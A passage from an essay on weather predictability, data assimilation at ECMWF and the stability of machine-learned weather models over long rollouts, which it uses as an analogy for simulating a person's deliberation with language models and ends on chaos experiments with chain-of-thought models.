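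Errors spread faster at smaller scales, which limits how far ahead forecasters can predict. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from systems of 1,000 km to the largest scales and 2.5 days to spread from 500 km to 1,000 km, with the time halving again at each smaller step. Perfect knowledge of the weather down to 1,000 km would then give a five-day horizon. Knowledge down to 500 km would extend it to 7.5 days, and down to 250 km to 8.75 days. The horizon would never reach ten days, however fine the observations.

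Leaving the small scales out of the model doesn't slow the growth of error. Bednář and Kantz tested this in simplified atmospheres with one, two or three scales of motion. Two runs that started nearly identical stayed close for about 30 days with one scale, but for only about 10 with three. But when they forecast the two-scale atmosphere with the calmer one-scale model, the error reached a quarter of its ceiling in 4 days, compared with 13 days for a perfect model with an almost perfect start.

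Meteorologists accept the theory more readily than the model Lorenz used to support it. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a distribution of energy across scales that doesn't fit them. Durran and Gingrich (2014) add that large-scale errors may often limit forecasts of storm-sized weather more than errors that spread upward from the smallest scales do.

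Estimates of the cap on how far ahead weather can be forecast now range from about two weeks to more than three. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) collects several. One group found that reducing today's starting errors to a tenth would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In twin experiments with models that simulate individual storm clouds, errors levelled off at 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averages over many runs keep some skill to about 23 days.

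Vonich and Hakim got much further with GraphCast. They adjusted its starting conditions for 61 dates in 2020 to fit the next 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts were detectably better than unadjusted ones until day 33. They stayed useful until day 27.5 by the usual standard, which is a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal weather. So GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from some starting conditions. This doesn't refute Lorenz's argument, because the adjustment used the weather being forecast, part of it compensated for GraphCast's own faults, and the model's grid is too coarse to represent the storms that cause Lorenz's fast-growing errors.

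We do not know whether deliberation has anything like small scales. One test is to start twin rollouts with smaller and smaller differences. If each reduction by the same factor keeps them in agreement for the same additional time, the difference grows exponentially. If the additional time keeps shrinking, there is a limit to how long they can agree. Sampling noise alone creates such a limit because it adds new differences at every step, so the test makes sense only at a temperature of zero or with the noise measured separately.

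### Ensembles and the spread test

An ensemble is a set of many forecast runs, called members, that start from slightly different conditions. According to Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, ECMWF starts a new 101-member ensemble every day for its six-week forecasts. Forecasters use the average of the members as a best guess and their spread to estimate how wrong that guess is likely to be.

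They can check the estimate. In a perfect ensemble the real weather is statistically indistinguishable from a member. Suppose the members scatter around their underlying average with variance σ². The real weather then scatters around it with the same variance. The mean of M members misses the underlying average slightly, with variance σ²/M, so the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

σ²(1 + 1/M)

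In a 50-member ensemble, the typical error of the mean should be about 1% larger than the typical spread. A single forecast gives only one draw of the error, so forecasters check this by averaging over many forecasts.

If the spread is typically 40 metres and the error of the mean is typically 60, the ensemble is overconfident, because its spread accounts for only 44% of the squared error. The two simulated hospital managers would also fail this test, since they ended 0.01 apart and were both wrong by at least 0.40.

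An ensemble's spread can match the error of its mean for the wrong reason. If the real scatter is 40 metres and every run also has the same 30-metre bias, the error of the mean will be about 50 metres. A forecaster who adds noise until the spread is also 50 metres will pass the test without removing the bias. It's better to remove the bias first, and also to check that the error is larger on days when the spread is larger.

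### Subtracting drift by lead time

ECMWF's seasonal forecasts run for seven months, long enough for bias to move the simulation away from the observed climate and toward the model's own climate. Much of this drift is the same every year, so forecasters can measure it and subtract it.

Forecasters run the current model from the starting conditions of many past years. For each starting month and lead time (the time from the start to the date being forecast), they estimate the drift by averaging the forecast minus the observation over those years. Suppose forecasts that start in May have on average been too cold for the tropical Pacific by 0.2°C in June, 0.5°C in July and 0.9°C in August. If this year's forecast for August is 26.3°C, the corrected forecast is 27.2°C. With 25 past years and individual errors that scatter by 0.6°C, the estimated drift is uncertain by about 0.12°C.

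Lorenz tried a similar correction in 1982, because the average forecast moved further from the average analysis as the range increased, even within ten days. He adjusted each component of the forecast to have the right mean and variability, which brought the error curve closer to the twin curve. He estimated and tested the correction on the same 100 days, which makes it look more effective than it is. He also advised against making it a permanent part of a model, because patching the output would probably lead to a dead end and improving the model's physics might help more.

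Correcting the variability can increase the average squared error, and Lorenz thought this was a fault of the measure. At six days, a map of normal weather with very faint noise added would have scored better than the ECMWF model on that measure, though it would contain no recognizable storms. A simulated person who is always mildly undecided might score well in the same way.

The correction removes only the part of the error that repeats, and it needs past cases as long as the forecast. Forecasters have many past seven-month periods to use, but there are no past cases of a deliberation longer than anyone has carried out.

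### What a simulation of reasoning would need to measure

None of these weather papers discusses simulated deliberation, so the list below is an inference from their methods. To test the hospital manager's rollout as forecasters test a forecast, someone would need:

- **A distance between two states of mind.** This could be the difference in her stated probability of closing the ward, together with a second measure based on her reasons, in case the two give different answers, as height and energy do.
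- **The saturation level.** How far apart are two unrelated states, such as those of two managers picked at random? Without this number, nobody can say whether an error of 0.2 is small.
- **Twin rollouts.** Many pairs that differ in one trivial detail would give the growth rate. Pairs with identical starts but different random draws would show how much of it is sampling noise.
- **Regular records of the real manager's thinking.** These take the place of analyses, and the simulating model must have no part in producing them.
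- **A fresh rollout from every record.** Monday's and Tuesday's rollouts would each predict Friday. Their difference gives a point on the twin curve, and their distance from Friday's record gives two points on the error curve.
- **Ensembles for many people and many decisions**, to compare the spread with the error of the mean.
- **Completed deliberations from the past**, sorted by how long they lasted, with some used to estimate the drift at each lead time and others held back to check the correction.

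## How weather centres correct a running forecast with observations

Weather centres have kept their models close to the real atmosphere for decades with data assimilation, which uses new observations to correct small errors before they grow. Without new data, a model diverges from the real weather within weeks, and subtracting its average drift afterwards can't put a particular storm back in the right place.

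### One cycle at ECMWF

ECMWF corrects its forecast in 12-hour cycles, according to its *IFS Documentation* (2026), which describes the system in use since 12 May 2026. Each cycle begins with the background, a short forecast that starts from the previous cycle's corrected state. The centre gathers observations from a 12-hour window, either 09:00 to 21:00 UTC or 21:00 to 09:00, and sorts them into 15-minute slots so that it can compare each one with the background for nearly the same time.

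The innovation is the observed value minus the value the background predicted. If a thermometer reads 13°C where the background had 10°C, the innovation is 3°C. The centre multiplies the innovation by the gain, a fraction that depends on the expected errors of the background and the thermometer, and adds the result to the background. With a gain of 0.8, the corrected temperature is 12.4°C. The corrected state is called the analysis, and the next short forecast starts from it.

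Many instruments don't measure the model's own variables. A satellite measures radiation that has passed through a great depth of air, and many combinations of temperature and humidity could produce the same reading, so the temperature can't be worked out from the reading alone. ECMWF therefore uses an observation operator to calculate what the instrument would read if the model's state were correct. The operator interpolates that state to the place of the measurement, usually taking the column of air there, and calculates the reading from it. The innovation is the difference between the real reading and the calculated one.

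The background is needed because observations are far too few to determine the whole state. Isaksen (*Data assimilation at ECMWF*, 2013) counted 11 to 13 million observations twice a day for 80 million variables, or about one for every six or seven variables. Model states can now hold about a billion variables (Arcucci, Healy and colleagues, *The convergence of machine learning and data assimilation in Earth system*, 2026). The background carries information from the past to the present and from observed regions to unobserved ones downstream (Penny, *Data Assimilation in a Time of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). If ships reported a storm yesterday, the model can still locate it today after it has moved over a stretch of sea with no instruments.

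### The update for one variable

Suppose a forecast f has an error with variance P, and an observation y of the same quantity has an error with variance R. Both errors average zero, and they are independent of each other. The corrected value is

x = f + K(y − f)

where K is the gain. The error of x is (1 − K) times the forecast's error plus K times the observation's error, so its variance is

A = (1 − K)²P + K²R

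The best gain makes A as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives (1 − K)P = KR, and therefore

K = P/(P + R)  and  A = PR/(P + R)

This is the one-variable form of the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. With a forecast variance of 4 and an observation variance of 1, the gain is 0.8. The corrected variance is also 0.8, but the two match only because the observation variance is 1. The corrected value is slightly more accurate than the thermometer reading alone, even though the forecast's typical error was twice the thermometer's.

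### How often the observations have to come

Between corrections the error grows again. Suppose it multiplies by a at each step, where a is above 1 and its logarithm is the Lyapunov exponent, and observations come every m steps. Suppose also that the model adds no error of its own. Variance is a squared quantity, so it multiplies by a^(2m) between one correction and the next. If the variance just before a correction is P, then just before the next one it is

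a^(2m) × PR/(P + R)

In a steady cycle this equals P again. Dividing both sides by P gives P + R = a^(2m) R, so the variance just before each correction settles at

P = R(a^(2m) − 1)

The long-run variance does not depend on the initial error. With a = 1.1, R = 1 and an observation every eight steps, the variance just before each correction settles at 3.6. A forecast that starts with a variance of 100 is down to 4.5 just before its second correction. *Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2020) reviews the same result for many variables.

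The formula also gives the longest safe interval. If the variance must stay at or below a tolerance T, then

m ≤ ln(1 + T/R) / (2 ln a)

For a = 1.1, R = 1 and T = 4, the limit is 8.4 steps, so observations have to come at least every eight steps. At nine steps the variance would settle at 4.6, above the tolerance of 4. The table gives the longest interval in whole steps for the same tolerance.

| Growth per step | R = 4 | R = 1 | R = 0.25 |
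|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 7 | 16 | 29 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Extra observations usually help more when they are spread over time than when they are taken together. Suppose the variance settles at 3.6 and the budget allows twice as many thermometer readings. Averaging two readings at every correction halves R and lowers the variance to 1.8. Taking one reading every four steps lowers it to 1.1, because the error has less time to grow between corrections. Carrassi and colleagues similarly found that, in a simplified atmosphere with 20 variables, more frequent observations reduced the error more effectively than more accurate ones did.

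The formula underestimates the error of real models, which add errors of their own. If the model adds a variance of 1 between corrections, the eight-step cycle settles at 4.8 instead of 3.6 and exceeds the tolerance. The tolerance also limits only the typical error, so with a variance of 4 and a bell-shaped distribution, about a third of the forecasts will still be off by more than 2. Using the formula to schedule checks by a real person would also require a measured value of a, which nobody has for deliberation.

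### From one variable to a billion

An observation of one variable can correct another when their forecast errors are correlated. Suppose the temperature forecast errors for two towns each have a variance of 4, with a covariance of 2. Only the first town has a thermometer, and its error variance is 1. An innovation of 3°C raises the first town's temperature by 2.4°C, as before. The gain for the second town is the covariance divided by the same total variance, 2/(4 + 1) = 0.4. Its temperature therefore rises by 1.2°C, and its variance falls from 4 to 3.2.

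In ECMWF's notation the gain for all variables at once is

K = BHᵀ(HBHᵀ + R)⁻¹

B holds the variances and covariances of the background's errors, R holds those of the observations' errors, and H is a linear approximation to the observation operator. For a single variable that the instrument measures directly, the formula reduces to P/(P + R). For a billion variables, B would have a billion billion entries, so no centre can write it out in full.

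Variational methods avoid computing the gain by searching for the best state directly. In the one-variable case, the search looks for the x that minimizes

(x − f)²/2P + (y − x)²/2R

The Kalman update gives the state that minimises this sum. ECMWF uses four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), which extends the sum over time. It looks for the state at the start of a 12-hour window from which the model's path best fits the observations in every time slot, with a penalty for moving away from the background. An observation from 20:00 can therefore correct the state at 09:00. To save computing time, ECMWF runs the full model to get the innovations, finds the correction with a simpler linear model at lower resolution, and repeats the process four times.

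A longer window includes more observations, but it also makes the search harder, because in a chaotic model a small change at the start can have large and complicated effects by the end. ECMWF doubled its window from six to 12 hours in 2000. According to an ECMWF report on that change, a 24-hour window was unsuitable for the system used at the time.

An ensemble Kalman filter gets the covariances from a set of forecasts instead. If the forecasts that are too warm in one town are usually too warm in the next, the filter corrects both towns together. ECMWF combines the two approaches. It runs an ensemble of assimilations (51, according to ECMWF's *Atmospheric general circulation component*) and uses their spread to estimate how uncertain the background is in that day's weather.

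### Observing the directions in which errors grow

A direction here is a pattern of error across many variables, such as a storm that is too far west along with its winds and rain. Some of these patterns grow and others fade. Suppose a system has only two, one that multiplies by 1.1 at each step and one that multiplies by 0.9. After 50 steps without observations, an error in the fading direction shrinks to half a percent of its original size, while an error in the growing direction reaches 117 times its original size. All the observations should therefore be used to correct errors in the growing direction.

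*Degenerate Kalman filter error covariances and their convergence onto the unstable subspace* (Bocquet, 2016) proves a general version of this for linear systems with a perfect model. The Kalman filter's remaining uncertainty ends up entirely in the directions in which errors grow or stay level. If the observations cover those directions well enough and the initial uncertainty includes them, the uncertainty that remains doesn't depend on the initial uncertainty. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017) credits Anna Trevisan and her collaborators with the first methods that correct only these directions.

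There may be very few directions in which errors do not fade. Carrassi and colleagues cite an atmospheric model with about 100,000 variables that had only 24. Their own 20-variable model had four, and an ensemble of five members was enough to reduce the error sharply. The fifth member is needed because one degree of freedom goes into the ensemble's average. Adding more members did not reduce the error further.

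They also tested what happens when most observations are missing, using Lorenz-96, a standard toy model of the atmosphere, with ten variables and four directions in which errors didn't fade. Each observation had an error variance of 1.5, and each run lasted 100,000 correction cycles. When the filter received measurements of ordinary variables, its error kept falling as more were added, up to all ten. Measurements along those four directions were enough for nearly the best possible accuracy, at least with the largest ensemble, which had 800 members. Adding measurements along the other six directions never made the result worse, so there was no benefit in discarding data.

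The experimenters in that test computed the growing directions from the true state, which no weather centre knows. Forecasters have to estimate them. Carrassi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that estimated the growing directions in a larger simulated atmosphere and placed one extra observation in each cycle where the estimated growing error was strongest. The resulting analysis was dramatically better than with an extra observation at a fixed or random place.

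The four-direction result also weakens when the model has faults. In a ten-variable test with random error added at every step, errors in fading directions sometimes grew for a while before they faded. Without correction, the average error variance reached about 800 times the amount added per step in the slowest-fading direction, and about 28 times in the next. A forecaster with an imperfect model therefore has to watch some directions that fade in the long run. Slow processes also add directions to watch. When Carrassi and colleagues coupled their atmosphere to an ocean, six directions grew or stayed level, but ten more faded so slowly that the ensemble needed about 15 members.

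Weather centres measure the value of their instruments by withholding data from the forecast. In August 2026, ECMWF's *OSEs with IFS and AIFS* compared such experiments in the centre's physics-based and machine-learned forecasting systems. The experiments withheld, in turn, all conventional measurements, microwave and infrared satellite data, and radio occultation, which measures how the atmosphere bends satellite navigation signals.

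### How the corrections go wrong

The gain is only as accurate as the variances used to calculate it. Suppose the true error grows by 10% a step, but the filter's calculation assumes no growth. Observations with a variance of 1 come at every step, and the first forecast has a variance of 4. The calculated variance shrinks with each observation, so the gain falls from 0.8 at the first correction to 0.09 at the eleventh and 0.02 at the fiftieth. If the calculation had included the growth, the gain would have settled at 0.17. From the eleventh correction on, each correction removes less error than the next step of growth adds, and eventually the forecast runs almost as if there were no observations, which forecasters call filter divergence.

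When a filter underestimates its errors, the innovations are much larger than they should be. If the forecast and observation errors are independent, the variance of the innovations should be P + R. If that sum is 5 but the measured variance is consistently 12, the filter has underestimated P, R or both. The usual remedy is inflation, which multiplies the ensemble's spread by a factor above 1 to keep the gain from shrinking too far. Carrassi and colleagues attribute part of the need for inflation to errors in uncorrected directions, which spread into the corrected ones without appearing in the filter's calculated variance.

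Quality control can make divergence worse, because a good observation looks wrong when the forecast is bad. ECMWF squares the difference between each observation and the background forecast, then compares the result with the sum of their expected error variances. For ordinary weather stations, it flags a reading more than three expected standard deviations from the background but rejects it only beyond 18. A later check reduces the weight of observations that disagree with the analysis as it develops, but an observation can regain its weight if nearby observations agree with it.

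Biased instruments are harder to detect. Averaging a thousand readings from a thermometer that reads 1°C too warm removes the random error but leaves the bias. The readings will tend to be warmer than the model's forecasts, but they would also be warmer if the thermometer were right and the model 1°C too cold. ECMWF estimates instrument biases along with the weather, separately for groups such as each type of satellite channel or aircraft. If it did this for every instrument, it could adjust good instruments to fit a bad model, so it needs some anchor observations with little bias of their own. In the stratosphere, radio occultation provides them. The centre also runs an automatic warning system that, as Dahoui describes it, flags suspicious changes in the data for scientists to investigate.

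Errors shared by the forecast and the observation are harder to detect, because they make the innovations smaller. Such an error can arise when someone uses the forecast to help interpret an instrument's reading. If the two errors in the earlier example, with variances of 4 and 1, have a correlation of 0.5, the filter still uses a gain of 0.8 and calculates a corrected variance of 0.8. The true value is 1.12, so the observation alone would have been more accurate. The variance of the innovations also falls from 5 to 3, which makes the forecast seem more accurate than it is. Only independent evidence can reveal the problem, such as reliable measurements that were not used in either the forecast or the analysis.

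A fault in the model can also bring the error back after every correction. Suppose the model adds 0.5°C of warmth between corrections and the gain is 0.8. The forecast eventually alternates between 0.625°C too warm before each correction and 0.125°C too warm after it. The error stays small only because the observations keep reducing it. If the model then runs for ten intervals without them, it ends up more than 5°C too warm. Repeated corrections in the same direction are a sign of such a fault. Here they average −0.5°C, which cancels the warmth that the model adds each time.

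ECMWF uses this signal to estimate a correction to the model's equations along with the state. Since May 2026 this correction has varied over the day, to capture biases that follow the daily cycle of heating and cooling. It applies to the stratosphere and the air near the ground. It is active only during assimilation, so the model's bias can return in the longer forecasts that start from the analysis. Estimating the correction requires trustworthy observations, because a biased instrument would also push the analysis the same way cycle after cycle.

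### What machine learning has changed

Neural networks now beat the best physics-based models on many measures of forecast quality when both start from the same analysis. But conventional assimilation usually still produces that analysis, and it also produced the decades of past weather data on which the networks trained. Arcucci and colleagues list several uses of machine learning inside working assimilation systems. One is a new observation operator for microwave readings over sea ice. Others monitor incoming data for anomalies or correct the forecast model's errors in the stratosphere for ERA6, a new reconstruction of past weather. The specialists expected such hybrids to dominate over the next five years and thought fully learned systems were unlikely to replace physics-based ones where the stakes are high.

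Researchers have also trained networks to do the assimilation itself. *Align-DA* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model, which generates a weather map by gradually removing noise. The model worked from a 48-hour forecast and from simulated observations covering 1% of the map. The team then tuned it towards maps that were accurate, physically consistent and good starting points for a further forecast, and its analyses improved. The simulated observations came from ERA5, the reconstruction that also served as the truth, so the test didn't include the faults of real instruments.

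Other systems go straight from observations to a forecast. Penny, who heads the weather team at the company Sofar Ocean, objects that Aardvark, one of these systems, has no background or repeated cycle, so it carries nothing forward from earlier corrections. Its developers also used ERA5 both to train it and to judge its forecasts, which could hide any error that Aardvark and ERA5 share. Another system, FuXi Weather, runs in a cycle with eight-hour windows, but its analyses are less accurate than ERA5, which makes its forecasts worse.

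In a later talk, *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution*, Penny (2026) argues that many learned models are poorly suited to the cycle. A network trained to minimize average squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths away the small differences that grow in the real atmosphere. Ensemble methods rely on those differences to estimate which errors are correlated. Arcucci and colleagues are less certain, noting that recent operational networks lose predictability over time much as physics-based models do, and that the weaker error growth in some networks may come from how they were trained.

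Penny's strongest evidence is a 2025 experiment by Slivinski and colleagues, who repeatedly corrected several learned models with surface-pressure observations, using an 80-member ensemble Kalman filter. All of them did worse than a physics-based model from the US weather agency NOAA, run at a coarse resolution of one degree. Only a hybrid of physics and machine learning kept running for more than 30 days.

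## Machine-learned weather models run far beyond their training horizon

A learned weather model that runs without corrections is the closest physical parallel to a language model that imitates a person. Both learn from past records what usually comes next, and each then takes its own output as input. The weather model learns from about 40 years of ERA5 data, and each step usually covers six hours.

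### A few steps in training, thousands in use

During training, the network predicts the next state from a real one, and the training program adjusts it to reduce the error. Some developers add short rollouts, in which the network continues from its own predictions. According to Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect* (2026), GraphCast trained on 12 steps, or three days, at a time, and the second version of FourCastNet on two steps at most. A two-year run takes 2,920 steps, and after the first few, all of the input is the model's own output, which may be unlike anything in its training.

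Accuracy over one step is a poor guide to how a model will perform over a long run. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, trained small versions of two models, Aurora and SFNO, without the shortcuts that carry information past some layers. Removing them raised the one-step error by only about 11% for Aurora and 5% for SFNO, but Aurora's seasonal cycle in near-surface temperature went wrong after 8 days, and SFNO's after 78.

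### How long runs fail

The same team ran eight published models for two years and timed three kinds of failure: blow-ups, in which the highest or lowest values grow exponentially; loss of the seasons; and far too much detail at scales below 400 km. The table gives the day each failure began for the temperature two metres above the ground.

| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasons | Too much fine detail |
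|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, SFNO, DLESyM | None in 730 days | None | None |
| Pangu-Weather | None | 126 | None |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

No single check detects every kind of failure. Pangu-Weather never blew up, but it settled into one unchanging state, probably because its input doesn't include the date. AIFS kept reproducing the seasons for well over a year, although its 500-hectopascal height had started to blow up near the poles on day 21. Some models slowly drift warmer or colder than their reference climate even within ten days, according to *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026).

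Blurring comes from training on squared error. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the best forecast by that measure is half a storm in each. In general, according to Penny, the variance of a forecast that ideally minimizes squared error equals the variance of the real weather minus the average variance of what could follow from the same state. So if the real variance is 10 and 3 of that is unpredictable, the forecasts will have a variance of only 7. Penny cites a finding that such models resolve detail only down to 500–700 km, although their grid points are about 28 km apart. Generative models, which draw one possible outcome at random, restore the fine detail, but Penny objects that its placement is a guess.

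A run can also look realistic after it has stopped reflecting its starting point. Lehmann and colleagues started Aurora from a picture of a cat, and it still went on to produce realistic weather. They also gave Aurora and AIFS the real weather of 1 January labelled as 1 June, and within days both models were following the June seasonal cycle. By analogy, a rollout could keep producing plausible days for some hospital manager long after the facts about this particular manager had stopped affecting the output.

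### The missing butterfly effect

In 2023 Selz and Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the butterfly effect in the strict sense, the fast small-scale error growth of Lorenz's 1969 argument. They ran five forecasts from 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America, with starting states that differed by only a thousandth of ECMWF's estimated uncertainty. For comparison, they ran ICON, a physics-based model, on a 2.5 km grid that can represent thunderstorms directly. In ICON, the variance in wind between the five forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather, the differences grew from the start at only roughly the rate of errors in large weather systems, which double about once a day.

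In 2026 Selz and Craig repeated the test with five more models. Aurora behaved like Pangu-Weather. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some fast early error growth, but the errors grew evenly across the map, whereas in ICON they grew mostly where rain fell. When they ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on CPUs instead of GPUs, the fast growth disappeared, because it had come from numerical noise in the hardware.

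They also reduced the starting differences step by step and measured how long the forecasts stayed close to each other. With ICON, on a coarser grid, each reduction added less time than the last, which suggested a limit of 12 to 13 days. With Pangu-Weather and Aurora, each reduction added about the same amount of time, as if the atmosphere had no limit to its predictability. GraphCast's gains did level off, at about 15 days, but the noise caused this. Twin rollouts of the hospital manager could mislead in either way, since a language model might be less sensitive to small differences than she is, or noise in its hardware might be mistaken for sensitivity.

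Later evidence mostly agrees, though some of it is weaker than it appears. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models that generate ensembles, including FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of AIFS, from a single starting date. In all four, the differences spread to larger scales over time, as expected. They conclude that such models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. But three of the four already had as much spread at the 400 km scale as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread there was saturated, so they could not have shown rapid growth at that scale. Only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM started well below that level and failed to catch up.

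In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute learned models' lack of a butterfly effect to coarse training data. They used a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, and trained 12 networks with the same design and measure of error on different data. Networks trained on just the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well, but their errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. A network trained on all the variables at the finest interval came close to the true growth rate, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Selz and Craig suspect instead that errors in analyses such as ERA5 keep the networks from learning the effect. Those errors can't be the whole explanation, because the toy atmosphere's data had none.

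Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, shows a similar pattern. The 24-hour network forecasts usefully for 9.3 days and shows no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, errors grow rapidly early on, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may simply be because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps and can add an error at each one.

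Low sensitivity has benefits too. A coarse model can learn the average effect of thunderstorms without inheriting their errors, which is probably one reason learned models forecast so well. But low sensitivity is another reason not to treat agreement between runs as evidence of accuracy. Suppose small differences in the real manager's thinking double every two days, while differences in the simulation grow an eighth as fast, doubling every 16. Two simulated runs that start 0.01 apart would be only 0.015 apart after ten days, while two real versions of her would be 0.32 apart. Anyone who used the simulation to decide how often to consult her would also wait about eight times too long between consultations.

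### Starting states fitted to later weather

Vonich and Hakim interpret the missing butterfly effect differently, based on their month-long forecasts with GraphCast. To find a better starting state, they ran a forecast, measured its error against ERA5 at every step, and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would alter that error. They then changed the state to reduce the error and repeated the process, first for two-day forecasts and then for longer and longer ones. This cut the ten-day error by at least 77% for each of the 732 starting times they tried in 2020. The changes were about as large as the errors that analyses normally contain.

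They argue that if small-scale errors limited forecasts to about two weeks, no starting state should lead to a skilful forecast of the real weather a month ahead. Since such states exist, the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for at least a month, and small-scale errors may affect it only weakly. The changes to the starting states also make some physical sense. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But adding the average change alone reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

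The other explanation is that the starting states compensate for GraphCast's faults. The search can adjust about 10.8 million numbers, although these amount to only 1.6% of the month of weather they have to match. The small gains in Pangu-Weather favour this explanation, but not decisively, because that model accepts only part of the adjusted state.

Starting states fitted to 14 days of weather gave better forecasts than unadjusted ones until nearly day 30. The improvement after day 14 may just be ordinary forecast skill, because the fit had brought the model close to the real state on that day, and a forecast from there would keep some skill for about another two weeks.

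By November 2026, Vonich and Hakim were less sure of the longer horizon themselves. They left the starting state unchanged and fitted a separate small change to GraphCast's network for each day of the forecast. This cut the ten-day error by 87%, compared with 79% for adjusted starting states. A fit with that much freedom can match one particular stretch of weather without capturing anything general, and they now ask where meaningful fitting ends and overfitting begins. Until someone checks the adjusted starting states against independent observations, it seems safer to interpret the adjustments as compensating for model error.

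### One-step accuracy against long-run realism

Faults carry forward in a rollout because each step relies on the last output. Liu and colleagues show that reducing this reliance makes the next-step prediction worse, because the best prediction uses the previous state exactly as it stands, faults included. If a program first adds random noise to that state, the network has to rely more on what states are usually like. Earlier faults then matter less, but the network also loses real information. With enough noise, it produces a realistic state unrelated to the one before.

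If a quantity varies around its average with a variance of 1 and the program adds noise with a variance of 0.25, the best estimate of the original value keeps 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the noisy value's departure from the average. An inherited error that would have grown by 10% in the next step now shrinks by 12%, so a in the one-number error equation falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. But b rises, because the estimate is typically off by about 0.45 even when the previous state had no error.

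Most earlier methods fix this balance in advance. The self-refining surrogate, which Liu and colleagues call SNS, sets it again at every step:

1. A fast network predicts the next state.
2. SNS estimates how noisy the previous state and the new one look.
3. It adds that much noise to each and then gradually removes it, first from the previous state and then from the new one.

SNS moves unusual states back toward those in the training data and hardly changes states that look normal. It kept a simulated turbulent flow realistic for 15,000 steps and a two-layer model of ocean and atmosphere turbulence for 20,000. The fast network alone matched the true flow closely at first but later drifted, and in one comparison it had blown up by step 30,000. Liu and colleagues judged long-run realism mainly from pictures and from how energy was distributed across scales, because they had no accepted measure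 for it. SNS also cannot detect whether a normal-looking state is the right one for a particular run.

### Longer training rollouts and corrections during the run

The fast network's developers had already trained it on several steps at a time, the more common remedy. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) describes a typical recipe for ACE, a learned climate model. After ordinary one-step training, training continues on rollouts of 1, 2, 4, 12 or 20 steps, chosen at random but mostly short, using the last step of each. This exposes the network to its own errors, but it can also blur the output. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) reports that training on rollouts lowers long-range error while making forecasts resemble the average of an ensemble.

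A newer remedy corrects the network's output during the run, without changing the network. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts of AI weather* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the thickness of a layer of air depends on its temperature and humidity. FourCastNet 3 predicts all three separately, so its predicted thickness can differ from the thickness calculated from its predicted temperature and humidity. The gap between the two shows how unphysical the state has become. In 20 uncorrected runs, this gap passed a fixed threshold at least 58 days before each blow-up. When it first did so, the global average temperature near the ground was typically still within 0.1°C of the real one.

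Their program, HADRIAN, starts making corrections when the gap reaches the threshold. From then on, it nudges the heights of pressure surfaces toward agreement with temperature and humidity at every step, and pulls back tropical winds and ground temperatures that leave their normal range for the season. All 40 corrected runs lasted two years, while all 40 uncorrected runs failed. The corrected runs were too cold by 0.14°C for starts in 2021 and 0.44°C for starts in 2023, but they kept 93–97% of the real variability along storm tracks. In single trials on five other models, HADRIAN helped four but failed to stabilize FuXi.

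Some other models have run much longer. Lehmann and colleagues cite runs of up to 1,000 years for ACE2, a version of ACE. *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (2025) reports century-long runs for several generative models trained on a simplified climate simulation.

| System | Longest stable runs reported |
|---|---|
| SNS with a fast network, simulated turbulence | 20,000 steps |
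| FourCastNet 3 with HADRIAN | 50 years, in five runs |
| NeuralGCM, part physics and part network | 40 years, from 22 of 37 starting states |
| Generative models of a simplified climate | 100 years, or 146,095 steps |
| ACE2 | 1,000 years |

These systems rely on long records of normal behaviour. HADRIAN's threshold comes from 16 years of ERA5 data, and ACE's developers keep the version of the network that best reproduces the long-term climate, even if another version predicts single steps better. Without such records for a very long deliberation, someone could still check whether the simulated manager's stated view fits the reasons she gives, much as HADRIAN compares two values for the same layer of air. However, no physical law determines how closely the view and the reasons should agree.

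## Small changes in a language model's chain of thought

In 2026 several researchers tried weather forecasters' twin experiment on language models, running one model twice from almost the same state. The runs separated, but in ordinary text generation this mostly happened in a sudden jump, so the doubling times used for weather are hard to apply.

### A hidden difference until one token changes

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes a chain of thought before it answers. One prompt asked for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel, and another asked how childhood experiences shape personality. The program always chose the most likely token, so sampling added no randomness.

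They changed the prompt's embedding, the set of numbers that represents its tokens inside the model, because changing a word would have been too coarse. Each change had a random direction and a fixed size of about 0.0004. A much smaller change would have been indistinguishable from the hardware's rounding errors. A much larger one would have altered the first token of the answer, and the experiment would then have compared the answers to two unrelated prompts.

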